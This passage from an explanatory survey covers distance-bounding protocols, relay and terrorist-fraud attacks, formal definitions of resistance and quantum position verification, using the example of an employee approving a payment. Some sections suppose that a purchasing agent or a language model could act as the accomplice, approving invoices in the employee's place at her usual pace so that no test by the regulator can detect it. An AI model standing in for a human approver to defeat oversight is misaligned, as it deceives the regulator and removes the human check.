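Suppose noise corrupts 5% of the answers. A terminal that requires all four answers to be correct rejects an honest card 19% of the time and accepts the relay 32% of the time. If it allows one error, it rejects the honest card only 1.4% of the time but accepts the relay 74% of the time. These rejection and acceptance rates are the error probabilities α and β from the definitions of completeness and soundness. More rounds can make both small, because an honest card gets 95% of its answers right and the relay gets only 75%.

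### When the prover cheats without a helper

Mafia fraud assumes that Dana is honest, but in distance fraud a dishonest prover, acting alone, makes itself appear closer than it is. If Dana could reprogram her card, she might stay at home and have it send each answer before the challenge arrived. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, she would have to guess every challenge, since the commitment stops her from choosing M afterwards, so her chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, she knows both rows in advance and can safely answer early wherever they agree, as in round 4 of the table. They agree in half the rounds on average, and she guesses in the others, so her chance is (3/4)ⁿ.

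Distance hijacking requires an honest prover near the terminal. In *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues define it as an attack in which a dishonest prover exploits honest parties to give the verifier false information about its distance. Suppose Dana's colleague Tom is using his own card at the terminal, which runs the signed version of Brands and Chaum's protocol. Dana lets Tom's card complete the timed rounds, then blocks its final message and sends one with the same bits and her own signature. The terminal has measured the distance to Tom's nearby card, but the record names Dana.

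Tom has done nothing wrong and need not notice anything. Cremers and colleagues found that all the proposed protocols structured like Brands and Chaum's were vulnerable, and that designers could repair them without adding messages or cryptographic operations. Protocols like Hancke and Kuhn's are less exposed because their timed answers depend on the prover's key. But the team showed that even these may fail if a different distance-bounding protocol is running in the same place.

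Hancke and Kuhn explicitly assume that the prover does not collude with someone closer to the verifier. Researchers call such collusion terrorist fraud, and neither of the two protocols was designed to stop it.

### Payment cards and car keys

The protocols above date from 1993 and 2005, but payment cards have been slow to adopt this kind of protection. Mastercard's specifications have included a Relay Resistance Protocol since 2016. The terminal and the card exchange nonces, and the terminal compares the time this takes with limits that the card supplies. After three failed attempts, it rejects the payment as a possible relay. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) found no bank-issued cards with this protection and had to buy a test card for *Practical EMV relay protection*. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on contactless payments, still described the protection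 as apparently unavailable in cards or terminals, citing earlier work.

The protocol times whole messages in the payment software instead of single bits, which makes the timing less precise. Radu and colleagues measured the variation by holding the test card at different heights and angles above a reader. Its replies in the timed exchange took about 40 to 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16 milliseconds. By the distance formula, 15 milliseconds corresponds to more than 2,000 kilometres. A reader that accepts this much variation from honest cards must also allow enough time for a relay, and the team successfully relayed the test card with a simple setup.

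They got much steadier results from a lower layer, which handles basic contact between card and reader. The fastest and slowest replies to one command differed by only 2.36 microseconds there. That difference still corresponds to about 350 metres, so timing at this level can't prove that a card is within arm's reach. It can expose a relay because the relay's electronics add delay, but this guarantee is weaker than one based on the speed of light, since electronics get faster.

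This work has led to an amendment to the standard for contactless cards, called "Relay attack protection mechanisms". ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, registered the final draft for formal approval on 8 April 2026. According to the project's page, *ISO/IEC Standardisation work*, the mechanism can serve access control, ticketing and identity credentials as well as payments. A staff card like Dana's could therefore use it. EMVCo, the card companies' standards body, has announced another way to time the exchange in Mastercard's protocol, so the payment industry is still adjusting its own version.

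Keyless cars face the same attack. A thief near the car and another near the owner's key can relay the signal that opens the door, and Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua noted in 2015 that ready-made devices for this were on sale online. Newer digital keys, including some car keys on phones, measure distance with ultra-wideband radio, which spreads each signal over a very wide range of frequencies so that its arrival time can be measured much more precisely. Hancke and Kuhn give the rule of thumb that the distance resolution is the speed of light divided by the bandwidth. A common type of contactless card uses about 300 kilohertz, which gives a resolution of about a kilometre. Ultra-wideband uses about 500 megahertz, which gives 60 centimetres, and careful processing can improve on that.

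Attacks on these systems usually target the receiver's estimate of when a signal arrived. If a radio symbol (the piece of signal that carries one or a few bits) lasts long enough, an attacker can recognise it from its first part and send the rest early. The receiver then registers an earlier arrival time for the whole symbol, which shortens the measured distance even though no signal has travelled faster than light.

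Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026) showed in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* that the attacker doesn't need to recognise the symbol, and can instead filter the signal so that it resembles a slightly earlier copy of itself. In simulations of Bluetooth Channel Sounding, a recent distance-measuring feature of Bluetooth, this shortened the measured distance by up to 18 metres, enough to make a card in the car park seem to be in the finance office. The security checks in the Bluetooth specification had difficulty detecting the attack. The team also built a prototype of the filter from ordinary components, which showed that the approach is feasible in hardware, but they did not use it to attack a commercial lock.

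Ultra-wideband is harder to attack because its symbols last only nanoseconds. Anliker and colleagues consider it infeasible to shift the signal's arrival time without knowing the symbols in advance, if the receiver is set to favour security over reliability, though they cite an earlier attack on one form of ultra-wideband ranging. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) finds that the security of Wi-Fi ranging also depends on settings. Attacks that reduce the measured distance become considerably more practical if a known key or a reused counter makes the ranging signal predictable. A verifier therefore needs to know which radio a terminal uses and how it is configured, not just that it uses distance bounding.

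### What a pass establishes

Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua point out that these protocols detect unexpected delay, not relays as such. If the terminal accepts any card within 10 metres, a relay from the room next door can pass with fast enough equipment. The company has to choose the limit to suit the building.

The result also depends on who runs the terminal. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, describe distance bounding as "trivially broken" when the terminal is dishonest. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol convinces only the terminal and anyone who trusts it, since the terminal shares the card's key and could have produced the answers itself. Brands and Chaum's signature is better evidence, since it shows the regulator that Dana's card handled those particular bits. But the card doesn't sign the times,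 because only the terminal measures them, and a dishonest terminal could record false ones. To rely on the distance, the regulator would have to run the terminal or trust whoever does.

Suppose the regulator runs the distance-bounding protocol over a radio link that resists the known attacks, and Dana has not helped anyone nearby. A pass then shows that a device able to answer with Dana's key is within a few metres. If nobody can copy the key from her card, that device is her card.

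The card answers in nanoseconds, far faster than any person can react, so the timed rounds don't require Dana to do anything. If the card is in a drawer under the terminal, the rounds run the same way whether Dana is reading the €40,000 invoice or asleep at home.

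## What happens when the person being checked helps the relay?

Suppose Dana is at home and decides to help her assistant, who is at the approval terminal, release the €40,000 payment as though she were there. She could send him her card, or a copy of the key inside it, but he could then approve any payment in her name until somebody cancelled the key. She would rather help him with this one payment and keep the key to herself.

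Terrorist fraud is a relay attack in which the distant prover helps an accomplice but does not hand over the long-term secret. The name comes from Desmedt and has nothing to do with terrorism. Here Dana is the distant prover, and the accomplice is whoever or whatever answers at her terminal, which could be her assistant or the purchasing agent connected to a small radio device.

In *A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol*, Avoine, Bultel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a passenger who lets a friend use the travel pass on his phone for a single trip. He would not let the friend use it at will, because he could be caught and held responsible. Most defences against terrorist fraud rely on this reluctance.

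### Why Hancke and Kuhn's protocol fails

In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the card computes its two rows of answers before the timing starts, so Dana has time to help. Her assistant passes the nonces back and forth. Her device computes the rows, say R⁰ = 1001 and R¹ = 0111, and she sends him all eight bits. When the terminal sends the challenges 0, 1, 0 and 0, his device looks up 1, 1, 0 and 1 and returns each bit immediately. Every answer is correct and on time, and adding more rounds would not change that.

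Dana's key stays secret, because the outputs of a pseudorandom function don't reveal its key. The next session will have new nonces and therefore new rows, so the assistant can't pass again without her help.

The attack requires Dana to get the rows out of her device. An ordinary staff card wouldn't let her read them, but she could if the protocol ran in an app on a phone she had modified. Researchers who study terrorist fraud generally assume that the prover has this much control over the device.

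Brands and Chaum's protocol has the same weakness. Dana chooses the secret bits M and tells them to her assistant, who can then answer every challenge. Afterwards he reports the challenges to her, and she can sign them at home because nobody times the signature. *Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols* (2010) notes more generally that a colluding prover needs to share only what goes into the timed answers and can relay everything else. It suggests timing an exchange that requires the prover's private key, but decryption is too slow for precise timing.

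### Making the answers reveal the key

Bussard and Bagga addressed this problem in 2005 using secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares that are useless until someone has all of them. If the two possible answers in each round are shares of a piece of the prover's key, an accomplice who has both answers has that piece.

In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, this requires one change. The card still computes R⁰ with the pseudorandom function, but it now sets R¹ = R⁰ ⊕ K, where K is its long-term key. With the four-bit key 1110, the rows could be the same as before:

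| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row R⁰ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row R¹ = R⁰ ⊕ K | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the assistant computes, R⁰ ⊕ R¹ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Dana sends both rows, her assistant combines them to get her key, 1110. He can then compute the rows for any later session himself. If she sends only one row, he must guess whenever the terminal asks for the other, so he is right with probability 3/4 per round. Over 20 rounds, his chance of passing is about 0.3%.

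This change endangers honest users. Vaudenay's *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* describes an attack that Kim and colleagues had found. Suppose Dana is honest and standing at the terminal, and a thief has put a device between the terminal and her card. In round 1, the terminal sends 0, but the device sends the card a 1. The card returns 0, the first bit of R¹, and the device passes this on. The terminal expected 1, the first bit of R⁰, so it rejects the card. The thief concludes that the two rows differ in round 1, so the first bit of the key is 1.

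If he does the same in round 4 of another session and the terminal accepts, he knows that the rows agree there, so the fourth bit is 0. The rows change each session, but their difference is always K, so he can learn the whole key at one bit per session.

Kim and colleagues' own protocol, Swiss-Knife (2008), prevents this with a final message. After the timed rounds, the card computes F(K, transcript), where the transcript includes the challenges it received. The terminal checks this value before it reveals whether it accepts. If a thief has changed a challenge, the card's transcript doesn't match the terminal's, so the terminal rejects the card regardless of the key bit, and the thief learns nothing.

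The final message should also make ordinary relays harder, although published estimates differ. Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua put a relay's chance of success against Swiss-Knife at (3/4)ⁿ, while Avoine, Bultel and colleagues put it at (1/2)ⁿ.

### Slightly wrong answers

Hancke pointed out in 2012 that Dana can get around this defence by handing over rows with as many mistakes as the terminal allows for radio noise.

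Suppose the protocol has 200 rounds and a 200-bit key, and the terminal accepts any card with at least 180 correct answers. Dana picks 20 rounds and flips one of the two bits in each. The terminal requests the flipped bit only half the time, so her assistant will give about 10 wrong answers on average and at most 20, and he will pass easily. Dana can still compute the final Swiss-Knife message for him, since it isn't timed.

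When he combines the two rows, he gets a version of the key with 20 wrong bits, but he doesn't know which ones. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. A nearly correct key is useless for computing new rows, since even one wrong bit makes the output of F unrelated to the correct output. Dana must put the errors in the same 20 places every time she helps, because errors in different places would cancel out over several sessions and reveal the key.

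### How useful must the help be afterwards?

The noise attack shows that help can leak a lot about the key and still be useless to the accomplice later. A definition of resistance therefore has to specify what the accomplice can do with the help afterwards, and researchers have proposed several such definitions.

Dürholz, Fischlin and two colleagues proposed the simulation-based definition, SimTF, in 2011. It compares p_A, the accomplice's chance of passing with the prover's help, with p_S, the chance that a simulator passes alone in a new session. The simulator is a program that receives everything the accomplice saw. The protocol is resistant if, for every way of helping, some simulator achieves p_S ≥ p_A, which means the accomplice could use what it saw to pass later without the prover, with at least the same probability.

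Fischlin and Onete, in *Terrorism in Distance Bounding*, consider this too strict for cheap devices and add a game-based definition, GameTF. It compares the accomplice's later chance of success with that of the best mafia fraud, in which the attacker has had no help. A protocol meets the definition if earlier help makes any later attack more likely to succeed than that.

These definitions can give opposite results. Suppose the assistant always passes with Dana's help and later passes half the time without it, while a thief who never had help has a one in a million chance. This is a successful fraud under SimTF, because 1/2 is less than 1, but not under GameTF, because 1/2 is far more than one in a million. GameTF seems closer to what Dana would care about in this case, since few people would accept a 50% risk of impersonation. But GameTF would also rule out an attack that raised the chance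 from one in a million to two in a million, an increase that would worry almost no one.

Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay define collusion fraud so that the accomplice may receive help in many sessions before attacking alone. Vaudenay then proposes a stricter condition, soundness, borrowed from proofs of knowledge. It requires an extractor, a program that computes the prover's key from what everyone near the terminal saw in several successful sessions.

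| Definition | A protocol is resistant if the help lets someone later... |
|---|---|
| SimTF | pass alone at least as often as with help |
| GameTF | pass more often than the best relay against an honest prover |
| Collusion fraud | attack successfully with a stated probability, after enough helped sessions |
| Soundness | compute the key from several successful sessions |

The definitions also differ on whether Dana and her assistant may talk during the timed rounds. SimTF forbids it because the clock should expose any delay. Fischlin and Onete point out that the clock exposes only a full loop from the terminal through the assistant to Dana and back. If a badly designed terminal derived all its later challenges from the first one, the assistant could guess the first answer and forward the challenge to Dana, who could then work out the remaining answers in advance. Fischlin and Onete's stronger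 version, strSimTF, therefore allows any communication except the full loop.

Fischlin and Onete recommend the simulation-based definitions for electronic passports and voting, and GameTF for uses such as public transport. An approval terminal for large payments is presumably closer to passports and voting than to public transport.

### What stronger definitions cost

Fischlin and Onete also designed the first protocol with a proof of SimTF security, a version of Swiss-Knife with a back door. Anyone may send the terminal a special flag and a guess at a secret string, and the terminal accepts the guess with a probability that falls as the number of wrong bits rises. If it accepts, it then checks that the timed answers repeat its challenges. An honest card never uses this mode. It exists so that an accomplice who has received nearly correct rows from Dana can use them again, which removes the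 advantage of the noise attack.

The protocol protects the company better against Dana but protects her less well against thieves, because a thief can also use the back door by guessing the string at random. Vaudenay calculates that this raises the thief's chance per round from 1/2 to 3/4. If the protocol has 144 rounds and the terminal requires 90% correct answers, his chance of passing rises from about 2⁻⁸⁰ to about 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 260,000. Getting back to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes 724 rounds.

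Vaudenay also found a problem with a proof about a simpler variant of Swiss-Knife. The variant uses one key for the pseudorandom function and a separate key, y, for the difference between the rows, which makes its resistance to ordinary relays easier to prove. If Dana gives her assistant R⁰ and y, he will always pass. Afterwards he still knows y, but he can't produce the final message without the other key, so y gives him no useful advantage. Fischlin and Onete had proved this variant secure under GameTF. Vaudenay concludes that either the proof is wrong or the definition fails to capture what it should.

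Such disagreements are hard to settle because, in Vaudenay's terms, resistance to terrorist fraud is non-falsifiable. Normally, one working attack refutes a claim of security. Here, a critic must show that an accomplice can pass with help and also prove that the help didn't give away the key. That proof is easy for Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, since it follows from the assumption that F is pseudorandom, but for other protocols it can be as hard as proving them secure.

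The SKI protocol, by Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay, handles noise differently. Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin had shown that a protocol needs three shares instead of two, and each round of SKI has three possible challenges and three answers, which are shares of a bit y. The first two answers are random bits, and the third is chosen so that the exclusive-or of all three is y. A thief who changes a challenge can learn at most two answers, which reveal nothing about y.

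The bit y is the exclusive-or of a selection of key bits. The terminal chooses a new selection for each session, so y is the same in all its rounds. If Dana gives her assistant all three correct answers in most rounds, he can find y by majority vote, even if she corrupts the answers in the other rounds. To hide y, she has to corrupt about half the rounds, and in those he has the right answer to at most two of the three challenges. On average, he can then answer at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 of the challenges correctly, or about 83%, so the terminal must require more than 83% correct answers.

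If it demands 90%, there isn't much room between the two figures, and it takes many rounds to tell them apart reliably. Vaudenay gives these numbers:

| Attack on SKI, with 90% of answers required | Rounds for a success chance of 2⁻²⁰ | Rounds for 2⁻⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Man in the middle | 76 | 353 |
| Distance fraud | 163 | 724 |
| Collusion | 531 | 2,388 |

Protecting honest users at the 2⁻²⁰ level, a chance of about one in a million, takes 76 rounds, and deterring collusion takes seven times as many. Vaudenay concludes that neither SKI nor Fischlin and Onete's protocol offers good security with practical parameters.

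Even 531 rounds would do little to deter Dana from helping once. Each session gives her assistant one bit of information about her key, so he would need roughly 128 sessions to work out a 128-bit key. Under SKI, a prover who colludes habitually risks revealing her key, but the regulator may be worried about a single payment.

### Help that the accomplice can replay

Avoine, Bultel and colleagues avoid the problem of leaking keys altogether. In their protocol, TREAD, the accomplice never learns the prover's key, but can reuse the help as it is. A session works like this:

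1. Dana's card picks two random rows, α and β. It signs them, encrypts the rows and the signature, and sends the result, e, to the terminal.
2. The terminal decrypts e, checks the signature, and returns a random row m.
3. In each timed round, the card answers with the next bit of α if the challenge is 0, and with the next bit of β ⊕ m if it is 1.
4. The terminal accepts if every answer is correct and on time.

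The row m prevents a simple distance fraud. Without it, Dana could make α and β identical and send her answers before the challenges arrived.

To help her assistant, Dana has to give him e and the matching answers. Suppose α = 1001 and β = 1101. When the terminal sends m = 1010, he needs the rows 1001 and 0111. The next day he sends the same e. The terminal now picks m = 0011, so he computes β ⊕ m = 1110 and passes without Dana's help. The proof of SimTF security works the same way. The simulator reruns the accomplice, corrects the answers for the new m, and passes at least as often as before.

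Dana could leave out a few answers, so that her assistant passes only some of the time. But the team proves that if his chance of passing isn't negligible, he can learn the missing answers by trying repeatedly, until he passes almost every time. An outsider who overhears an honest session learns only one of the two answers in each round, so he can replay e but gets each later answer right with a probability of only 3/4. TREAD therefore needs at least twice as many rounds as a protocol where an outsider's chance is 1/2 per round, for the same protection against outsiders.

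Most authentication protocols reject old messages, but TREAD's deterrent depends on accepting them. If a cautious company set its terminal to refuse any e it had seen before, the assistant could use Dana's help only once, and terrorist fraud would work again.

The terminal also obtains α and β, so a dishonest terminal can replay them elsewhere. *Computational and symbolic analysis of distance-bounding protocols* (Toro Pozo, 2019) describes such an attack on the version with public-key encryption. Dana's card starts a session with a dishonest terminal, which decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for an honest terminal and impersonates her there. Toro Pozo also found a distance-hijacking attack that works with either kind of encryption. TREAD's security model excludes both attacks because it assumes honest terminals. That assumption would be risky if Dana's company ran one terminal and the regulator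 ran another.

### A computer-checked survey

*Post-Collusion Security and Distance Bounding* (Mauw, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition of resistance to terrorist fraud that a computer can help to check. Toro Pozo, one of the team, explains in his thesis that post-collusion security means a protocol's guarantees hold in sessions that start after the collusion has ended. This is desirable for an ordinary login, because one lapse then does no lasting damage, but a designer trying to prevent terrorist fraud wants to avoid it. Under the definition, a protocol resists terrorist fraud if every kind of help that lets a distant prover pass also makes later sessions insecure.

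Toro Pozo examined more than 25 distance-bounding protocols and variants with Tamarin, the tool Kodathala and colleagues used to check their approval design. Nineteen were vulnerable to terrorist fraud. Only three passed every test: Swiss-Knife, Bussard and Bagga's protocol, and one by Reid and colleagues. Three designs for contactless cards failed, including Mastercard's relay protection and NXP's MIFARE Plus, which some companies issue to employees. Toro Pozo designed versions of them that resist terrorist fraud, but expects any such repair to need major changes to the standard.

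A protocol that passes in Toro Pozo's model may still be vulnerable. The model replaces all the timed rounds with a single challenge and answer, and it treats the cryptography as perfect. It also leaves out radio noise, so it can't represent Hancke's attack, and Swiss-Knife passes even though Dana could defeat it with slightly wrong rows. Bussard and Bagga's protocol passes too, although Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin found that two shares aren't enough.

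A protocol can also count as resistant to terrorist fraud because it is insecure. A thief can defeat one design based on ultra-wideband radio without any help, so later sessions are insecure whatever Dana does, and the design meets the definition. That resistance is useful only in a protocol that also stops ordinary relays.

Resistance is also hard to prove because Dana can help in an unlimited number of ways. A single counterexample shows that a protocol fails, but a proof of resistance has to cover every way Dana could help. In *Symbolic analysis of terrorist fraud resistance*, Debant, Delaune and Wiedling prove that, under mild conditions, the colluding prover has one best strategy. A checker then needs to examine only that strategy, in a single arrangement of at most four participants. They and Toro Pozo both criticise an earlier method by Chothia and colleagues, which, according to Toro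 Pozo, wrongly reported Hancke and Kuhn's protocol as resistant.

### Does quantum communication help?

The problem is still open in 2026. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (Bogner, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) examines a quantum version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol that Abidin proposed in 2019. The terminal sends each challenge bit as a qubit, a quantum system such as a single particle of light, and encodes it in one of two ways, called bases. This looks like good protection against relays because anyone who measures in the wrong basis gets a random result and disturbs the qubit, and nobody can perfectly copy an unknown qubit.

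Before the timed rounds, the card uses its key and the nonces to compute which basis to use for reading each challenge and which to use for sending the bit back. Dana can therefore send her assistant both lists of bases, just as she sent him the two rows. He then does exactly what her card would have done, and without noise he passes with probability 1. He can't copy an unknown qubit, but he doesn't need to, because he knows which basis to read it in. The next session has new lists, so he can't pass again without her help.

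The protocol isn't clearly better against thieves either. The strongest known relay attack on an honest prover succeeds with probability 7/8 per round, so reducing its overall chance of success to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes 416 rounds, compared with 193 for Hancke and Kuhn's original protocol.

Bogner and colleagues suggest three remedies. Designers could tie the timed answers to the long-term key, as Swiss-Knife does. They could use a much larger set of challenges, so that Dana would have to hand over an enormous table of answers. Or they could keep the key and the lists in tamper-resistant hardware that even Dana can't read. The team leaves the design of an improved protocol to future work. It also notes Verschoor's 2022 finding that a quantum protocol's resistance can depend on subtle details of the definition.

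### Who is deterred?

Of these defences, only the hardware prevents Dana from helping. With Swiss-Knife, SKI or TREAD, her assistant can still get the €40,000 payment approved, and the terminal's record of it will look like any other. These protocols are called resistant because he may be able to reuse her help later. Designers assume that a rational prover will foresee this and refuse to help.

Dana might well refuse if the accomplice were a colleague she didn't quite trust. He could approve a payment to his own account next month, and her name would be on the record. But she could report her card lost the next morning and the company would cancel the key, so she would be deterred only by the harm he could do before then.

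It also matters where the accomplice could use the help. Avoine, Bultel and colleagues discuss protocols with a back door that might let the accomplice impersonate the prover at only one particular terminal, and they call this a threat "the prover may accept". Dana's company may have only one terminal, in which case this restriction would not limit the accomplice there.

If the accomplice is the purchasing agent, the prover may want the key leak that was meant to deter her. Suppose Dana wants the approval requests to stop interrupting her. A protocol that leaks her key to the agent lets it keep helping her without a new arrangement each time. The same is true if her employer has told her to let the agent approve everything. A prover who trusts her accomplice this much can hand over the key, and one who doesn't might put it in a program that limits what the accomplice can do with it.

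## What is provably impossible against a willing accomplice?

Terrorist-fraud resistance discourages an accomplice from helping but does not detect the help, and for some kinds of help no protocol could do better. Four limits matter, and each depends on assumptions that a designer may be able to avoid.

### Handing over the whole secret

Suppose Dana gives her assistant everything on her card, including the secret key, the software and any counters it keeps. The terminal receives only the card's replies, which the software computes from the key, some random numbers and the incoming messages. If the assistant's device runs the same software with the same key, each possible reply is exactly as likely as it would be from the card. The device is beside the terminal, so its replies also arrive on time.

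*Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols* states as a corollary that an attacker who has all the prover's secrets can produce every message the verifier expects without involving the prover. If he is also closer to the verifier than the prover is, the measured time is shorter.

The proof doesn't rely on a flaw in the cryptography, so longer keys and extra rounds make no difference. For this reason, every definition of terrorist-fraud resistance excludes a full hand-over. Under SimTF, the simulation-based definition, a hand-over even counts in the protocol's favour, because the assistant can pass later as often as he does now. A protocol can therefore meet the SimTF definition and still release the €40,000 while Dana is at home.

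The argument assumes that Dana can copy the secret and that the terminal recognises her only by that secret. The first assumption fails if her card hides its key even from her, because she then has to send him the card itself and can't use it while he has it. Fingerprint and face checks are meant to remove the second assumption.

### When no test can tell the difference

The hand-over illustrates a general argument that applies to any evidence a regulator might collect. Let a transcript t be everything the regulator receives about one approval, including every message and its arrival time. Each transcript occurs with probability H(t) if Dana reviews the payment honestly and C(t) if she colludes.

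A test is any rule for accepting or rejecting transcripts, whether a person, a statistical program or an AI model applies it. Let A(t) be the probability that the test accepts t. Then

Pr(accept, honest) = Σ H(t)·A(t)

Pr(accept, colluding) = Σ C(t)·A(t),

where each sum runs over all possible transcripts. If the colluders can produce the same messages at the same times with the same probabilities, H and C are equal, and so are the two sums. A test that accepts 95% of honest reviews then accepts 95% of false ones too.

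The regulator can also ask questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer. This doesn't help if the colluders can match the honest answer and its timing at every step, because the complete transcript then matches an honest one.

An imperfect imitation gives the regulator some chance. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that H and C assign to any set of transcripts. The two acceptance rates can differ by at most δ. In terms of the error rates α (rejecting an honest review) and β (accepting a false one), this means

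α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.1 and the regulator rejects 5% of honest reviews, it must accept at least 85% of false ones. A larger sample can help, because the difference can grow to as much as nδ for n independent approvals. A δ of 0.01 is therefore almost useless for judging one payment but might be enough for judging a hundred. If δ is zero, the difference stays zero however many records the regulator collects.

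Whether colluders can imitate an honest overseer depends on the case, and this general argument about tests doesn't show that they always can. An assistant without Dana's key can't compute her card's answers, and a card five kilometres away can't return them within nanoseconds. A helper who knows nothing about invoices will approve some that Dana would have rejected. In each case H and C differ, so a test might work. But if the helper is a language model that judges invoices as Dana would and answers at her usual pace, there may be no difference to detect.

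The same reasoning applies when Dana has no helper. Suppose she opens the invoice at 14:28, scrolls to the end and approves it at 14:32. She may have been thinking about the supplier or about her holiday. The transcript contains only messages and times, not her thoughts. If the regulator added an eye tracker, its data would become part of the transcript, and the same argument would apply.

Evidence of examination therefore has to be indirect, coming from something an attentive person would do that an inattentive or colluding one couldn't reproduce. Dana will approve a sound invoice whether or not she has read it, but her response to a faulty one might show whether she had.

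### Proving that somebody is in the room

A single terminal can set an upper limit on a device's distance but can't determine its exact position. In 2009, Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved that placing several verifiers around the building and combining their measurements doesn't solve this problem when the regulator faces colluders. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) summarises the result as showing that no classical protocol, meaning one that doesn't use quantum effects, can distinguish an honest prover at the claimed position from several colluders who are all elsewhere. The result concerns protocols in which position is the prover's only credential, so the prover has no secret key.

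The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line. Suppose one verifier is 300 metres west of the finance office and the other is 300 metres east. The western verifier sends challenge x and the eastern one sends challenge y, timed so that both reach the office at time zero. An honest device there computes an answer from x and y and immediately sends it to both verifiers. The answer travels at the speed of light and arrives 1,000 nanoseconds later.

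Now suppose the office is empty, with one colluder 30 metres to its west and another 30 metres to its east. The western colluder receives x early, by 100 nanoseconds, keeps a copy and forwards x to the eastern one. The eastern colluder does the same with y. Each forwarded challenge takes 200 nanoseconds to cover the 60 metres between the colluders.

| Event | Honest device in the office | Two colluders, office empty |
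|---|---|---|
| First challenge received | 0 ns | −100 ns |
| Both challenges known | 0 ns | +100 ns |
| Answer sent | 0 ns | +100 ns |
| Answer reaches the verifiers | +1,000 ns | +1,000 ns |

Each colluder answers 100 nanoseconds later than the honest device would, but is 30 metres closer to a verifier, which exactly offsets the delay. If the protocol uses random numbers, the colluders can agree on them in advance so that their answers match. The verifiers receive the same messages at the same times as in an honest run, so no test can distinguish the two cases.

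Computational assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, don't make the protocol secure. The colluders don't need to break a cipher, because they compute exactly what the honest device would have computed. The proof assumes that their equipment is as fast as the honest device. Real equipment might be slower, in which case the proof wouldn't apply, but the regulator would then be relying on the colluders not having faster equipment.

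The attack works because each colluder can both keep a challenge and pass it on. The 2009 paper restores security by assuming that the verifiers broadcast so much data at once that nobody can store it all. Chandran, Fehr and colleagues (2010), in an earlier paper also called *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, point out that such broadcasts may be difficult and limits on what attackers can retrieve may be hard to enforce. Keeping a secret inside a device that the colluders can't read or modify also helps, because they can't compute the answers without the secret.

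### Quantum position checks

Quantum communication looks like a natural defence, since a colluder can't keep an unknown qubit and also pass on a copy. In the scheme that Chandran, Fehr and colleagues proposed, the western verifier encodes a random bit in a qubit using one of two bases, and the eastern verifier sends the name of the basis. Both messages reach the office at the same time. An honest device measures the qubit in that basis and sends the resulting bit to both verifiers.

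If the western colluder measures the qubit at once, she may choose the wrong basis and get a random result. If she waits to learn the basis, her partner's answer will reach the eastern verifier late. If she forwards the qubit to her partner, her own answer to the western verifier will be late. The team proved that two colluders pass a round with a probability of at most about 0.89. Their chance of passing about 119 rounds in a row would be below one in a million.

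Chandran and colleagues presented this as unconditional security, but Buhrman and colleagues explain that the proof had implicitly assumed that the colluders shared no entangled particles. Measurements on entangled particles give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. A single entangled pair per round is enough to break the scheme:

1. The colluders share the pair before the round starts.
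2. The western colluder measures the verifier's qubit jointly with her half of the pair. This measurement gives her two random bits. It also transfers the qubit's state to her partner's half, possibly with a distortion that the two bits identify. This process is called teleportation.
3. The eastern colluder doesn't wait for those two bits. As soon as he knows the basis, he measures his half in it. The distortion can only leave his result unchanged or flip it.
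4. The colluders exchange what they know. The two bits tell them whether to flip the result, and they both send the correct answer on time.

The colluders do this without copying a qubit, and they need only one exchange of ordinary messages, as in the classical attack. Buhrman and colleagues extended the attack to every possible position-verification scheme. In their version, the colluders teleport states back and forth repeatedly without waiting for each other's measurement results.

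In its original version, the general attack required an amount of entanglement that grew doubly exponentially with the number of qubits. Beigi and König (2011), in *Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography*, reduced this to about n·2⁸ⁿ entangled pairs, up to a constant factor, for two colluders with n qubits each. For five qubits each, that is more than five trillion pairs. They also proved that certain schemes are secure if the colluders have less entanglement than an amount proportional to n and exchange only classical messages. Because this lower bound is linear and the attack's requirement is exponential, a designer can't tell from these two results how much entanglement a practical scheme could withstand.

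*Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues, 2025) cites several later lower bounds, the most recent from 2022. The review also describes a more ordinary obstacle, the loss of photons in transit. If the verifiers tolerate the loss of half the photons, a colluder can measure each one in a random basis and report it as lost whenever the guessed basis turns out to be wrong. A scheme that uses many more bases could remain secure when only about 4% of the photons arrive, assuming a perfect photon source and a 1% error rate.

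Experiments have so far tested only components. The review describes a 2025 study by Kanneworff and colleagues, who tested a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that emits single photons, as a source for one type of position check. They measured how well two photons from the same dot interfere. A working system would need good interference between photons from different sources, which is harder to achieve.

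Quantum position checks may therefore become secure against colluders with limited equipment, but colluders with unlimited entanglement could still defeat them unless the designer adds another assumption. Even a perfect check would prove only that something in the finance office had answered. Because the check tests only position, that could be a machine Dana's company had left there.

### Lending a key for one use

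Dana may not need an elaborate attack if she can lend her key safely. Encumbrance means holding a secret inside a program that limits how anyone, including its owner, can use it. A trusted execution environment can enforce these limits.

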